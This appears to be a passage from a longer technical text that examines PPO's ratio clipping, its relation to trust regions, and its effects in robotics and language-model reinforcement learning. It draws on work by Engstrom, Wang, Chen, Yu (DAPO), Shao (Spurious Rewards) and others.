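OpenAI's public PPO code includes several techniques that the 2017 paper barely mentions. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Are Deep Policy Gradient Algorithms Truly Policy Gradient Algorithms?*, studied four of them: rescaled rewards, a special initialisation of the networks, a learning rate that falls during training, and a clip on the value model's predictions, which is separate from the clip on probability ratios. They trained a simulated humanoid with all 16 combinations, using three random seeds and the best learning rate they found for each. The best average reward required the rescaling,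 the initialisation and the falling learning rate.

All 16 combinations included the ratio clip, so this experiment could not measure the clip's contribution. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues therefore combined the additions with different update rules in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020). The table gives average rewards on three simulated robots. The researchers based each of their estimates on at least 80 trained agents.

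| Update rule | Additions | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with clip | standard set | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO with clip | none | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| PPO without clip | chosen by search | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |
| TRPO | none | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| TRPO | chosen by search | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |

Switching from TRPO to PPO had no consistent effect. With the additions, PPO did better on Walker2d, about equally well on Hopper and worse on Humanoid. The additions raised the average on every task, by 17 to 20 percent for PPO and by 9 to 76 percent for TRPO. This is good evidence against the common belief that clipping made PPO better than TRPO. It is weaker evidence about whether PPO needs the clip, because TRPO has its own constraint.

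Engstrom and colleagues compared standard PPO with an unclipped version and concluded that clipping is not necessary for high performance. The scores on Hopper and Humanoid support this conclusion. On Walker2d, however, the unclipped version scored 13 percent lower, and the 95 percent confidence intervals do not overlap (2,701 to 3,024 without clipping, 3,157 to 3,426 with it). The paper describes the differences between the two versions as small, which seems to understate the gap on Walker2d.

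Engstrom and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately, and the learning rate they selected for the unclipped policy was 5 to 7.5 times lower than for standard PPO, depending on the task. They also capped the size of the whole gradient in the unclipped runs, but apparently not in the tuned PPO runs. Both versions made ten passes over each batch. So PPO can learn well without the clip, but the successful unclipped runs took much smaller steps.

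### Removing the clip without lowering the learning rate

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that training failed on all six of their robotics tasks when they loosened the clip from the usual $\epsilon = 0.2$ to $\epsilon = 0.6$ or removed it. They ran ten random seeds per task, and rewards fluctuated wildly during training under both changes. The policy also moved much further from the old one, and with $\epsilon = 0.6$ the KL divergence in the worst state reached values as high as 40. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence against the claim that PPO owes its performance to implementation details and not to the clip.

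The learning rate may explain most of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.0003 for their robotics experiments, while Engstrom and colleagues trained their unclipped policies at rates between 0.00002 and 0.0000725. If the failed runs used the listed rate, their steps were about 4 to 15 times larger. Clipping could then be essential at the higher rate but nearly unnecessary at the lower ones.

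On this reading, clipping makes training tolerant of large steps. That is useful even if a careful search could find settings that work without clipping, because such a search takes a lot of compute for a large model. Comparing training with and without the clip at a single learning rate would also be hard to interpret, since the result would overstate how much training depends on the clip if the rate is high and hide the clip's benefit if the rate is low.

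Limiting the number of optimisation steps is another way to control how far the policy moves. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* proposes optimising the unclipped surrogate for several passes and stopping early once a condition derived from theory holds. Its algorithm, Early Stopping Policy Optimization, significantly outperformed PPO across many continuous control tasks and also performed well in distributed training with many workers. Early stopping ends the whole update, whereas clipping removes the gradients of individual samples and lets the others keep changing the network. The result suggests that controlling the policy's total movement matters more than how it is controlled.

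### Does the policy stay in a trust region?

PPO does not keep the ratios inside the clipping interval. Wang and colleagues found that on Hopper, Walker2d and a robot-arm task called Reacher, more than 30 percent of the ratios were outside it at the end of an update. That figure includes ratios that moved against the direction of the advantage, so it is not a clip fraction. It still shows that $\epsilon = 0.2$ does not limit how far the policy can move and only sets when a sample loses its gradient.

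TRPO's theory limits KL divergence, so a policy could break the ratio limits and still stay in a trust region. In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues at MIT found that PPO kept the average KL divergence within the limit they had set for TRPO, both with the clip alone and with all its additions. This supersedes a 2018 finding from the same group. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that PPO with all its additions kept the average KL divergence low, while PPO with the clip alone did not, and inferred that one of the additions must be maintaining the trust region. The 2020 paper thanks a colleague for finding a bug in the initial implementation of PPO and TRPO, but doesn't say which results it had affected.

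Even that finding does not show that the clip was responsible. Engstrom and colleagues had tuned the learning rates for high reward, and they note that nothing in the objective limits the size of the first step on a batch. In their Humanoid runs, KL divergence rose during training for the clip-only version, but peaked halfway and then fell for standard PPO. Both versions used the same clip, so the difference must come from other parts of the training procedure.

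TRPO's proof uses a limit on the KL divergence at the worst state, but the practical algorithm limits only the average across states. Ilyas and colleagues found that the largest divergence in TRPO's runs was several orders of magnitude above the limit on the average. Good performance from TRPO is therefore not evidence that the worst-case guarantee held, and the same is true of PPO.

#### Ratios and KL divergence measure different things

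Even if clipping kept every sampled action's ratio within the limits, it would not enforce a KL trust region. Wang and colleagues proved that with three or more possible actions, the KL divergence can grow without bound while the sampled action's ratio stays within the interval, because clipping considers only that action's probability. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35, and the batch contains only the first. An update leaves that token at 0.30 but changes the other two to 0.699 and 0.001. The sampled token's ratio is 1, but the KL divergence is about 1.8, roughly 180 times the limit of 0.01 used in the original TRPO experiments.

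Conversely, Ilyas and colleagues note that a small KL divergence does not limit the largest ratio. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the other probabilities shrink in proportion, its ratio is 1,000. The KL divergence from the old policy is only about 0.001, well inside TRPO's limit. If the token's advantage were positive, a ratio clip would have cut off its gradient almost at once. So the clip is much stricter than a KL limit for rare tokens that the model samples, but it does not directly limit tokens that the model did not sample.

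The clipped objective removes the incentive to move towards distant policies but, unlike a trust-region constraint, does not exclude them. Ilyas and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified clipped objective. Unless clipping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, that objective has infinitely many optimal policies, and only one lies within the ratio limits. In practice, the outcome again depends on the optimiser, which starts at the old policy and takes a limited number of steps, so it may stop long before it reaches a distant optimal policy.

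#### A clip that does enforce a trust region

Li and colleagues take a more favourable view of the connection between clipping and trust regions. They constructed a clipped objective that, under standard assumptions about the network, gives exactly the same update as a sample-based version of TRPO. Their trust region uses total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, so changing two tokens' probabilities from 50–50 to 60–40 gives a distance of 0.1.

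The construction works because the samples share a budget. If a state $s$ occurs $T_s$ times in the batch and $\delta$ is the size of the trust region, then a sample's ratio may differ from 1 by at most

$$T_s\,\delta-\sum_{\text{other samples in } s}|r-1|$$

or by nothing if this number is negative. Take four responses to one prompt, with $\delta = 0.1$. The four opening tokens have a total budget of 0.4. If three of the ratios have each moved by 0.12, only 0.04 remains for the fourth. Ordinary PPO with $\epsilon = 0.2$ would let the fourth ratio move by 0.2 before clipping it, whatever had happened to the others.

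Li and colleagues derive PPO and GRPO by relaxing this objective in identifiable steps, which remove the shared budget, among other things. This may matter less for language models than it seems, because beyond the first few words, most of the text prefixes in a batch occur in only one response. The sum over other samples is then empty, and the shared budget becomes a separate limit for each token. But the equivalence is with a trust region estimated from sampled tokens, so it does not rule out the earlier example, in which the sampled token's probability stayed at 0.30 while the probabilities of the unsampled tokens changed drastically. It also does not provide a usable size for the region.

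#### Does a stricter limit lead to better training?

If clipping helps because it keeps the policy within a trust region, policies that stay closer to the old one should train better, at least up to a point. In line with this, Wang and colleagues report that training failed without a clip and with the loose clip, worked with the ordinary clip, and usually worked better still with rules that actively pull the policy back. Their main rule of this kind, which penalises KL divergence beyond a threshold, raised the average reward from 2,849 to 3,264 on Hopper and from 3,276 to 4,085 on Walker2d, but lowered it slightly on Swimmer.

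TRPO fits the pattern less well. It enforces its limit on average KL divergence fairly precisely, yet in the same experiments it scored lower than PPO on both HalfCheetah (1,840 against 4,600) and Humanoid (4,254 against 6,621). Wang and colleagues suspect that TRPO's second-order calculations become inaccurate when a robot has many joints. That is plausible, and it would mean that the trust region did not cause the low scores. Still, the results show that enforcing a trust region well is not enough for good training.

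Measurements by Ilyas and colleagues suggest that noise is part of the explanation. They compared gradients estimated from about 2,000 samples, a usual batch size, with a gradient estimated from ten million. On the humanoid task, the two were often almost uncorrelated, even while the agent was still improving. Late in training, the direction of PPO's update often raised the surrogate objective but lowered the true reward. Using far more samples solved this problem for TRPO but not for PPO. These results are from 2018, before the bug was fixed, so they warrant some caution.

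In such conditions, almost anything that keeps steps small should reduce the damage. Ilyas and colleagues similarly list noisy gradients and poor value estimates among the reasons that successive policies may need to stay close, and note that trust-region theory ignores these factors. The robotics experiments therefore support the conclusion that small steps stabilise training and that clipping helps keep steps small, but no experiment has shown that clipping works by keeping the policy in a region where TRPO's guarantee applies.

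### Clip fractions in language-model training

Language-model training usually stays much closer to the old policy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the clip fraction in GRPO training is usually below 1 percent. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, it averaged about 0.1 percent and never exceeded 0.2 percent. They used the common $\epsilon$ of 0.2, a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and 16 responses per question.

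Even these numbers may be slightly high. In their theory, Chen and colleagues count a token as clipped from above whenever its ratio exceeds 1.2, whatever the sign of its advantage. If the measurements use the same definition, they include tokens that kept their gradients.

These fractions are low partly because the learning rate is low and partly because a language model is nearly certain about many of its tokens. A token with a probability above about 0.83 cannot reach a ratio of 1.2, because its new probability would have to exceed 1. The clip still acts on many tokens. In a batch of 128 questions, with 16 responses to each and 1,000 tokens per response, a fraction of 0.1 percent is about 2,000 tokens.

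Chen and colleagues also trained without the clip. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still trained well, and its accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition-style problems, often improved. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH500 within 100 steps. But around step 150 its gradients exploded and its performance dropped sharply. With the clip, the same model improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B had.

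The paper presents this collapse as an example of what clipping prevents, and states that the clip maintains stability "by enforcing a local trust region". The example supports the claim about stability better than the claim about the trust region, because many kinds of restraint, including a lower learning rate, could have prevented the exploding gradients.

It is also only one run, and an unusual one, because Chen and colleagues gave the responses random rewards, so the updates contained no information about which answers were correct. Real rewards would give the gradients a consistent direction, which might make training less fragile, or more fragile because the policy would move further in the same number of steps.

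It is unclear why the Llama model collapsed and the Qwen model did not. Chen and colleagues mention Qwen's moderate size and its short context window of about 4,000 tokens as reasons for its stability. Size cannot explain much, because the two models have seven and eight billion parameters. Length is a more plausible explanation, because the Llama model's responses could run to 8,192 tokens. But the models also differ in their earlier training, and the experiment did not separate these factors.

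Making the clip stricter had only a small effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Chen and colleagues tried $\epsilon = 0.15$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, with six runs each, again with random rewards. Some runs failed to improve at each setting. The successful runs reached about 70 percent on MATH500 regardless of $\epsilon$, and a stricter clip tended to make them more alike. That fits the idea that clipping stabilises training, but this comparison leaves out the failed runs, where stability matters most.

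### More steps, older data and mismatched software

The low clip fractions do not carry over to every training setup, because ratios spread out as the policy takes more steps on the same data. A rough calculation shows how abruptly this can happen. Suppose each update changes a token's log-probability by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02, which is a change of about 2 percent in the probability. If these changes are independent and follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of the total change grows with the square root of the number of updates. The ratio exceeds 1.2 when the total change exceeds about 0.18.

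| Updates since sampling | Standard deviation of the total change | Share of ratios above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | practically none |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.0003% |
| 16 | 0.08 | 1.1% |
| 64 | 0.16 | 12.7% |

Going from 4 updates to 64 raises the share of tokens past the threshold from almost nothing to about one in eight. Halving the learning rate would halve the spread, so the trainer could take four times as many updates for the same share. Real updates are not independent, so token probabilities can drift much faster. If each update raised a token's probability by the same 2 percent, the token would pass the threshold at the tenth update.

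This helps explain why restraining the policy mattered so much in the original PPO experiments, which took hundreds of gradient steps per batch, and why the clip mattered so little in the original GRPO experiment, which took only one. Most language-model training now takes somewhere between one and hundreds of steps per batch, depending on how many minibatches the trainer makes from each batch and how often it reuses them.

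Asynchronous sampling adds to the number of updates. To keep expensive hardware busy, one group of machines can generate responses while another updates the model, so the model may have changed several times by the time a response reaches the optimiser. If the ratio uses the probabilities recorded at generation, it already differs from 1 before the first step on that batch. In the example above, a batch 64 updates old would arrive with about an eighth of its ratios above 1.2. The *Honor of Kings* system described earlier was an extreme case.

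The effect of the ordinary clip on old data depends on how the trainer computes the old probabilities. A trainer could discard the recorded values and recompute them with the current model when the batch arrives. Every ratio would then start at 1, even though the responses came from an older policy. The clip would limit only the movement from that point on, so a low clip fraction would not be evidence that the data are fresh.

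Numerical mismatch can also push a ratio past a threshold without any learning, as it did in Mao and colleagues' runs. If the mismatch is between the sampling and training software, recomputing both of the ratio's probabilities in the training software removes the false clipping, but the data were still sampled with the sampling software's slightly different probabilities.

Longer responses make all of this worse, because small changes accumulate over tokens. If every token in a response has a ratio of 1.001, the whole response becomes about 60 times as likely at 4,096 tokens and about 3,600 times as likely at 8,192, even though no token is near the clipping threshold. One of Li and colleagues' main criticisms of PPO and GRPO is that both limit each token separately and do not directly limit how far the policy drifts over a whole response. They expect such drift to be a particular problem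 in large asynchronous systems that train on several kinds of task at once.

So a token-level clip is a poor limit in some of the settings that most need one. It responds when individual ratios become large, which probably prevents some failures. But it cannot respond to a slow shift spread over thousands of tokens, or to staleness that the trainer has removed from the ratio.

### Can a clip that rarely acts still matter?

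Chen and colleagues argue that clipping has little direct effect on what the model learns. They split the objective into its value without the clip and the correction that upper clipping makes, and conclude that the correction is too small to provide a meaningful learning signal. With the settings of their Qwen2.5-Math-7B training, their bound implies that the unclipped part is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction.

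The calculation compares values of the objective, but the optimiser uses its gradients. At a ratio of 1.25 and an advantage of 1, the clip lowers the objective by only 4 percent, from 1.25 to 1.2, but reduces the token's gradient to zero. The change in the objective can therefore be a poor guide to the clip's effect on an update. The calculation also treats the learning rate as a direct step in a token's log-probability. In a real network, that probability depends on billions of shared parameters, so the same learning rate could produce a much larger or smaller change.

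A second reason for caution is that the clip's correction could build up over many steps if it favours the same kind of change each time. The unclipped part largely cancels, because with random rewards it is positive as often as negative. A consistent effect grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random effects add up only with its square root. If the factor of 17 is right, a correction that always pointed the same way could become as large as the accumulated noise after about 300 steps. Chen and colleagues themselves find that clipping has a systematic effect on entropy despite the low clip fraction.

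For stability, the average is an even less useful measure, because a few extreme tokens can cause most of the instability. Without a clip, the gradient on the logit of a token with a positive advantage grows as the token's ratio grows. If the token's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.04, its ratio is 40 and the gradient is about 38 times as large as at the start. In a minibatch of 64,000 tokens whose gradients are equally large but point in unrelated directions, most of the gradients cancel, and their sum is only about 253 times as large as a single gradient. Seven tokens with a ratio of 40 and a common direction would outweigh all the rest, although they make up only about 0.01 percent of the minibatch.

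Clipping removes the gradients of such tokens at a ratio of 1.2, long before they become this large. This also keeps the measured clip fraction low, because a token that no longer receives its own gradient is less likely to drift further and pull similar tokens with it. The clip fraction measured in a clipped run therefore doesn't estimate what fraction of ratios would pass the threshold without clipping.

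This mechanism would fit the sudden collapse of R1-Distill-Llama-8B after 100 apparently healthy steps, but Chen and colleagues did not trace the exploding gradients to particular tokens. The standard clip also only partly protects against the problem, because it leaves the gradient in place when a token has a negative advantage and a high ratio. A cap on the size of the whole gradient, like the one Engstrom and colleagues used in their unclipped runs, would limit both kinds of outlier. Testing whether the ratio clip adds anything to such a cap would require removing each separately, at several learning rates and with enough runs to compare how often training collapses.

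## Does clipping favour tokens that are already likely?

Clipping only one token in a thousand can still change what a model learns if the clipped tokens have something in common. Several papers argue that most of them are unlikely tokens in good responses. If so, clipping would hold back rare behaviour, while common behaviour could keep becoming more likely.

### The headroom argument

The best-known version of this argument is in *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes an openly released system for training reasoning models with a modified form of GRPO. In early runs with ordinary PPO and GRPO, the policy's entropy dropped quickly, and some groups of responses became nearly identical. Yu and colleagues attributed this partly to the upper clipping threshold.

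Yu and colleagues compare two tokens with positive advantages and $\epsilon=0.2$. A token with an old probability of 0.01 loses its gradient at 0.012, after a gain of only 0.002. A token with an old probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its increase. They call the unlikely token an exploration token and the likely one an exploitation token, and conclude that clipping restricts exploration.

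Chen and colleagues restate the argument as a formula, in which the largest gain the upper threshold allows is $\epsilon\,\pi_{\text{old}}$, proportional to the token's old probability. This limits only how far the token's own term in the objective can push its probability, and updates from other tokens can still raise it further.

Yu and colleagues report that the tokens clipped from above had a mean probability below 0.2 throughout training. This confirms that the clip mostly acts on unlikely tokens, but a ratio limit would produce this pattern almost automatically, because tokens with a probability above 0.83 can never reach the threshold. The measurement also doesn't show that the clipped tokens were useful. An unlikely token in a correct answer may start a new approach to the problem, or it may be an odd word choice that made no difference.

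### Clip-higher and its ablation

DAPO addresses this with clip-higher, which sets the two thresholds separately. Yu and colleagues raised $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.28, which moves the upper threshold for the token with probability 0.01 from 0.012 to 0.0128. They kept $\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ at 0.2 because they expected a larger value to push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero and shrink the range of responses the model samples.

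They trained Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and made 16 updates on each batch, so the clip could act on every update except the first. They tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with 32 attempts at each problem. The table shows the results as they added their changes one at a time.

| Training method | Average accuracy, percent |
|---|---|
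| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring responses that hit the length limit | 36 |
| + clip-higher | 38 |
| + penalty for overlong responses | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token in the batch | 42 |
| + leaving out questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

Clip-higher added 2 of the 20 points gained on AIME 2024, equivalent to 0.6 of a problem on the 30-problem test. Averaging over 32 attempts reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs, and the table has no error bars. The order of the changes may also matter, since Yu and colleagues tested clip-higher only on top of the length filter. Their evidence that clip-higher keeps entropy from collapsing is clearer than their evidence that it raises accuracy.

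### The same limits in logits

The contrast between 0.012 and 1.08 depends partly on measuring the limits in probability. The optimiser changes the model's parameters, which change the logits, so it is useful to ask how far a token's logit can move before the clip removes its gradient. Suppose that only this token's logit changes and the others stay fixed. To multiply an old probability $p$ by a factor $c$, the logit has to change by

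$$\Delta=\log\frac{c\,(1-p)}{1-c\,p}$$

This has no solution if $cp\ge 1$, so with $c=1.2$ there is none for tokens with a probability of 0.833 or higher. The table gives the change needed to reach each threshold.

| Old probability | Up to ratio 1.2 | Up to ratio 1.28 | Down to ratio 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.25 | −0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.58 | −0.41 |
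| 0.8 | 1.79 | never | −0.81 |
| 0.9 | never | never | −1.25 |

The headroom argument still holds when measured in logits, but in a different form. A token at probability 0.1 may gain ten times as much probability as one at 0.01, but the two have almost the same room to rise in logits. Large differences in logit room begin at a probability of around 0.5, so the upper threshold mainly favours tokens that already dominate their position over all the others.

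The last column shows how far a token's logit can fall before clipping removes its gradient when its advantage is negative. The limit is only 0.23 for a token with probability 0.01, compared with 1.25 for a token with probability 0.9. Clipping therefore stops the suppression of unlikely tokens after a smaller change in logit, just as it does their reinforcement. Considering only the upper threshold overstates how much clipping disadvantages unlikely tokens.

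Measured in logits, clip-higher gives a token at probability 0.01 about 35 percent more room to rise and a token at 0.5 about 42 percent more, and it removes the limit on increases for tokens between 0.78 and 0.83. Yu and colleagues are right that it leaves more room for unlikely tokens, but it adds at least as much for likely ones. Under the ordinary thresholds, the logits of unlikely tokens can fall slightly further than they can rise, and clip-higher reverses this small imbalance.

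#### How fast tokens reach the thresholds

Tokens differ in how fast they move as well as in how much room they have. With an advantage of 1, the gradient on a token's own logit is $r(1-\pi)$, which starts the round at 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 and at 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9. If each token occurs once in the batch and moves only under its own gradient in small steps, a token with probability 0.8 needs about 110 times as many steps to reach its upper threshold as a token with probability 0.01.

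This makes it even more likely that the clip acts on unlikely tokens. But it also weakens the suggestion that likely tokens gain probability quickly while the clip limits the others. To raise a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.999, its logit must rise by 4.7, and the push on it shrinks to about 0.001 along the way. The clip does not limit this rise, but the conversion from logits to probabilities slows it greatly.

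Raising the probability of a likely token can still make the other tokens much less likely. If the token at 0.9 rises to 0.99, the combined probability of all the others falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and each becomes ten times less likely if they shrink in proportion. Clip-low cannot prevent this, because the decrease comes from the positive advantage of a different token.

### Clipping bias under random rewards

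With real rewards, it is hard to tell whether a likely token becomes more likely because it is useful or because clipping favours it. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) removed the first possibility by assigning rewards at random, giving each response a 1 with a fixed probability and a 0 otherwise, regardless of its content.

The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, and random rewards don't depend on the response, so the expected advantage of each response is zero. Without the clip, the expected gradient is therefore also zero. Shao and colleagues define the clipping bias as the expected gradient with the clip minus the expected gradient without it, so under random rewards the bias equals the expected gradient with the clip.

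Write $\mu$ for the probability of a positive advantage times the average size of a positive advantage. The negative advantages must contribute $-\mu$, because the two add up to zero. With 16 responses per question and a fair coin, $\mu$ is about 0.48. A sampled token with ratio $r$ then contributes, on average over the random rewards,

$$\begin{cases}+\mu\,\nabla_\theta r & \text{if } r<1-\epsilon\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\epsilon\le r\le 1+\epsilon\\ -\mu\,\nabla_\theta r & \text{if } r>1+\epsilon\end{cases}$$

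Between the thresholds, the upward and downward pushes cancel. Above the upper threshold, clip-high removes the upward pushes and only the downward ones remain. Below the lower threshold, clip-low removes the downward pushes and only the upward ones remain. (One intermediate line in the 2025 appendix has an inequality sign the wrong way round, but the final result is correct.)

Both clips therefore push ratios back towards the interval between the thresholds. Neither formula has a separate term for how likely a token is, so clipping can favour likely tokens only if likely and unlikely tokens reach the thresholds in different circumstances.

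Averaging over all the tokens that the old policy might have sampled in a state $s$ makes this easier to see. The old probabilities cancel, and what remains is

$$\mu\,\nabla_\theta\big[\pi_\theta(L\mid s)-\pi_\theta(H\mid s)\big]$$

where $L$ is the set of tokens whose ratios are below the lower threshold, $H$ is the set whose ratios are above the upper one, and the gradient treats both sets as fixed. On average, the clip raises the total probability of tokens that have fallen too far and lowers the total probability of tokens that have risen too far. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the same two contributions and finds that they change entropy in opposite directions.

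The derivation assumes that a token's advantage is unrelated to its ratio. This is reasonable if the trainer uses each response only once, because the ratio has then moved only in response to the random rewards of other questions. On a second pass over the same responses, each token's own earlier gradient has also moved its ratio. Most tokens above the upper threshold then have positive advantages, and few have the negative advantages that would push their ratios back down. The clip still opposes movement away from the interval, since it removes only outward pushes, but the unclipped gradient no longer averages to zero.

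### A token at 0.85

Shao and colleagues illustrate the preference for likely tokens with a token whose old probability is 0.85. Its upper threshold is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the token never enters the region where clipping leaves only updates that lower its probability. It can fall below the lower threshold of 0.68, where only updates that raise its probability remain. Its own contribution to the bias is therefore never negative. A token with an old probability of 0.02 has thresholds of 0.016 and 0.024, and Shao and colleagues point out that it can easily exceed the upper one. They infer that clipping concentrates probability on tokens that are already likely.

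The slides that accompany *Spurious Rewards* go beyond the formula when they describe this as pushing the likely token's probability up even further. That token's own contribution is exactly zero while its probability is between 0.68 and 1, and it becomes positive only after the token's logit falls by about 0.98. For the token at 0.02, the interval is so narrow that both thresholds are easy to cross, and a small fall is enough to take it below the lower one, where its contribution becomes positive.

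The other tokens' contributions also matter. Suppose the only alternative to the likely token has an old probability of 0.15, with clipping thresholds at 0.12 and 0.18. The table gives the clip's average push on the likely token's logit at several points during a round.

| Likely token's probability | Its ratio | Other token's ratio | Push on the likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.67 | −0.09μ |
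| 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.33 | +0.16μ |
| 0.65 | 0.76 | 2.33 | +0.46μ |

At 0.90, clipping pushes the likely token down, even though that token's own contribution is zero. The other token has fallen below its lower threshold, so clipping pushes it up, which lowers the likely one. Clipping can therefore hurt a token at 0.85 as well as help it.

Clipping still favours the likely token, because it pushes back harder when that token's logit falls than when it rises. For a change of 0.4, the push has a strength of about 0.17μ after a fall and 0.09μ after a rise. After a large fall, as in the last row, both tokens are outside their intervals and their contributions reinforce each other. This cannot happen after a rise, because the likely token would need a probability above 1.02 to add its own downward push. The main effect of the unreachable upper threshold is therefore to remove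 a correction that would otherwise hold the likely token down.

In the example, the clip favours the likely token by correcting falls in its probability more strongly than rises. The clip has no average effect while that probability is between 0.82 and 0.88, so it does not steadily push the probability from 0.85 towards 1. Over many rounds, a likely token could gain from the uneven correction if random rises in its probability last longer than random falls.

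#### What the token probabilities show

Shao and colleagues tested their explanation by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with and without the clip. They tracked the average probability the model gave to the tokens in its sampled responses. This average rose during training with the clip and stayed roughly constant without it, as the headroom argument predicts.

But the average does not show which tokens gained probability. It rises whenever the policy becomes more concentrated, even if it concentrates on a token that was initially unlikely. A more direct test would group tokens by their probability before training and track each group. Shao and colleagues also found that runs without the clip varied greatly between random seeds, so a single comparison of two curves is limited evidence.

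Shao and colleagues initially presented the preference for likely tokens as a conjecture and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they more confidently attribute the gains under random rewards to clipping bias. Mao and colleagues still call this explanation a conjecture, and Chen and colleagues dispute that the bias is large enough to teach the model anything useful. Even if clipping moves probability towards likely tokens, accuracy may not improve, because those tokens may lead to wrong answers.

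### An older result on bandit problems

The headroom argument predates its use for language models. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, pointed out that PPO allows smaller changes to the probabilities of unlikely actions, and that raising one action's probability lowers the total left for the others. If a good action starts out less likely than a mediocre one, the mediocre action's probability can therefore grow faster and push the good action's probability down.

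They demonstrated this on a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions with fixed rewards. In their example, three actions have rewards of 1, 0.5 and −50 and starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. To make the mathematics tractable, they used a simplified algorithm that samples one action, moves its probability straight to its clipping threshold and divides the difference equally between the other actions. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the first step has three possible outcomes.

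| Sampled action | Chance | New probability of the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Second-best | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| Worst | 0.2 | 0.22 |

On average, the probability of the best action falls from 0.2 to 0.176, even though it has the highest reward. The algorithm samples the second-best action more often, and each sample raises that action's probability by 0.12, compared with only 0.04 for the best action. After six steps, the expected probability of the best action is about 0.001.

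More generally, Wang and colleagues proved that the best action keeps losing probability, on average, if its starting probability satisfies

$$|\mathcal A|\,\pi_0(a_{\text{best}})^2<\sum_{\text{other positive}}\pi_0(a)^2-\sum_{\text{negative}}\pi_0(a)^2$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and the sums cover the other actions with positive rewards and the actions with negative rewards. In the example, the left side is 0.12 and the right side is 0.32.

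The theorem depends heavily on the simplified algorithm. Because every sampled action moves all the way to its threshold, a reward of 1 has no more effect than a reward of 0.5. The example also uses raw rewards instead of advantages. PPO and GRPO subtract a baseline, so once the worst action's probability was close to zero, the second-best action's reward would be below the average and its advantage would be negative.

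The theorem also assumes that lost probability is divided equally among the other tokens, whereas raising one logit in a real language model takes probability from the others in proportion to their current probabilities. Under equal division, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the same right-hand side, each increase would take very little from any other token, so the condition would hold only if the best token started with a probability below about 0.002. The theorem shows that unequal headroom can trap a policy, but its condition does not predict when this happens to a language model.

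#### Experiments and an adaptive clip

Wang and colleagues also ran the full PPO algorithm on two bandit problems. PPO got stuck on a worse action in three of ten runs with discrete actions and two of ten with continuous ones. An ordinary policy gradient method found the best action, and Wang and colleagues inferred that the fixed clipping range was mainly responsible for PPO's failures. However, ordinary policy gradient methods usually take only one step per batch, so the comparison may not separate the effect of clipping from the effect of reusing the same samples.

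Their method gives a cleaner comparison because it changes only the clipping range. For each action, it finds the smallest and largest ratios possible for any policy within a chosen KL divergence $\delta$ of the old policy, and uses them as thresholds if they are looser than the usual ones. With $\delta=0.01$ and discrete actions, an action with an old probability of 0.01 gets thresholds of about 0.16 and 3.1, while one with an old probability of 0.5 keeps the usual 0.8 and 1.2. Unlikely actions can therefore change much more within a round, but the KL limit still restricts their effect on the whole distribution.

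This method found the best action in almost all the bandit runs. On six simulated robotics tasks, with ten seeds each, it raised the average reward on five (from 3,276 to 3,887 on Walker2d, for instance) and lowered it on Reacher. The KL divergence stayed similar to PPO's. Loosening the clip to $\epsilon=0.6$ for every action failed on most of the tasks, so the benefit probably came from adapting the range to each action, not simply from weaker clipping.

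Unlike clip-higher, the adaptive range lets the probability of an unlikely action with a negative advantage fall much further in one round. Yu and colleagues avoided this change because they feared losing such tokens. The robotics results suggest that it need not be harmful, but those policies choose continuous movements from a bell curve. When the centre of the curve shifts, a range of neighbouring movements becomes more likely again, whereas a language model that has nearly stopped using a token may have to sample that token to recover it.

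### A limit per round or over the whole run

Because the thresholds move with each round, even a token with probability 0.01 can become common. If its probability grows by 20 percent per round, it passes 0.5 after 22 rounds. With clip-higher and growth of 28 percent, it does so after 16. Training runs can last hundreds or thousands of rounds, so the headroom argument describes a limit on how fast a token's probability can rise, not a permanent cap on it.

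The limit on how fast a token's probability can grow can still determine which token the policy ends up favouring, because a token only has a gradient of its own in rounds where the model samples it, and an unlikely token is rarely sampled. If 16 responses pass through the same state in a round, a token with probability 0.01 has about a 15 percent chance of appearing in at least one of them. When it does appear, its own gradient can raise its probability by at most about 20 percent of its current value in that round, however good the response was. A competing token with probability 0.5 appears in nearly every round. If it also leads to correct answers, it may dominate before the unlikely token becomes common enough to be reinforced regularly.

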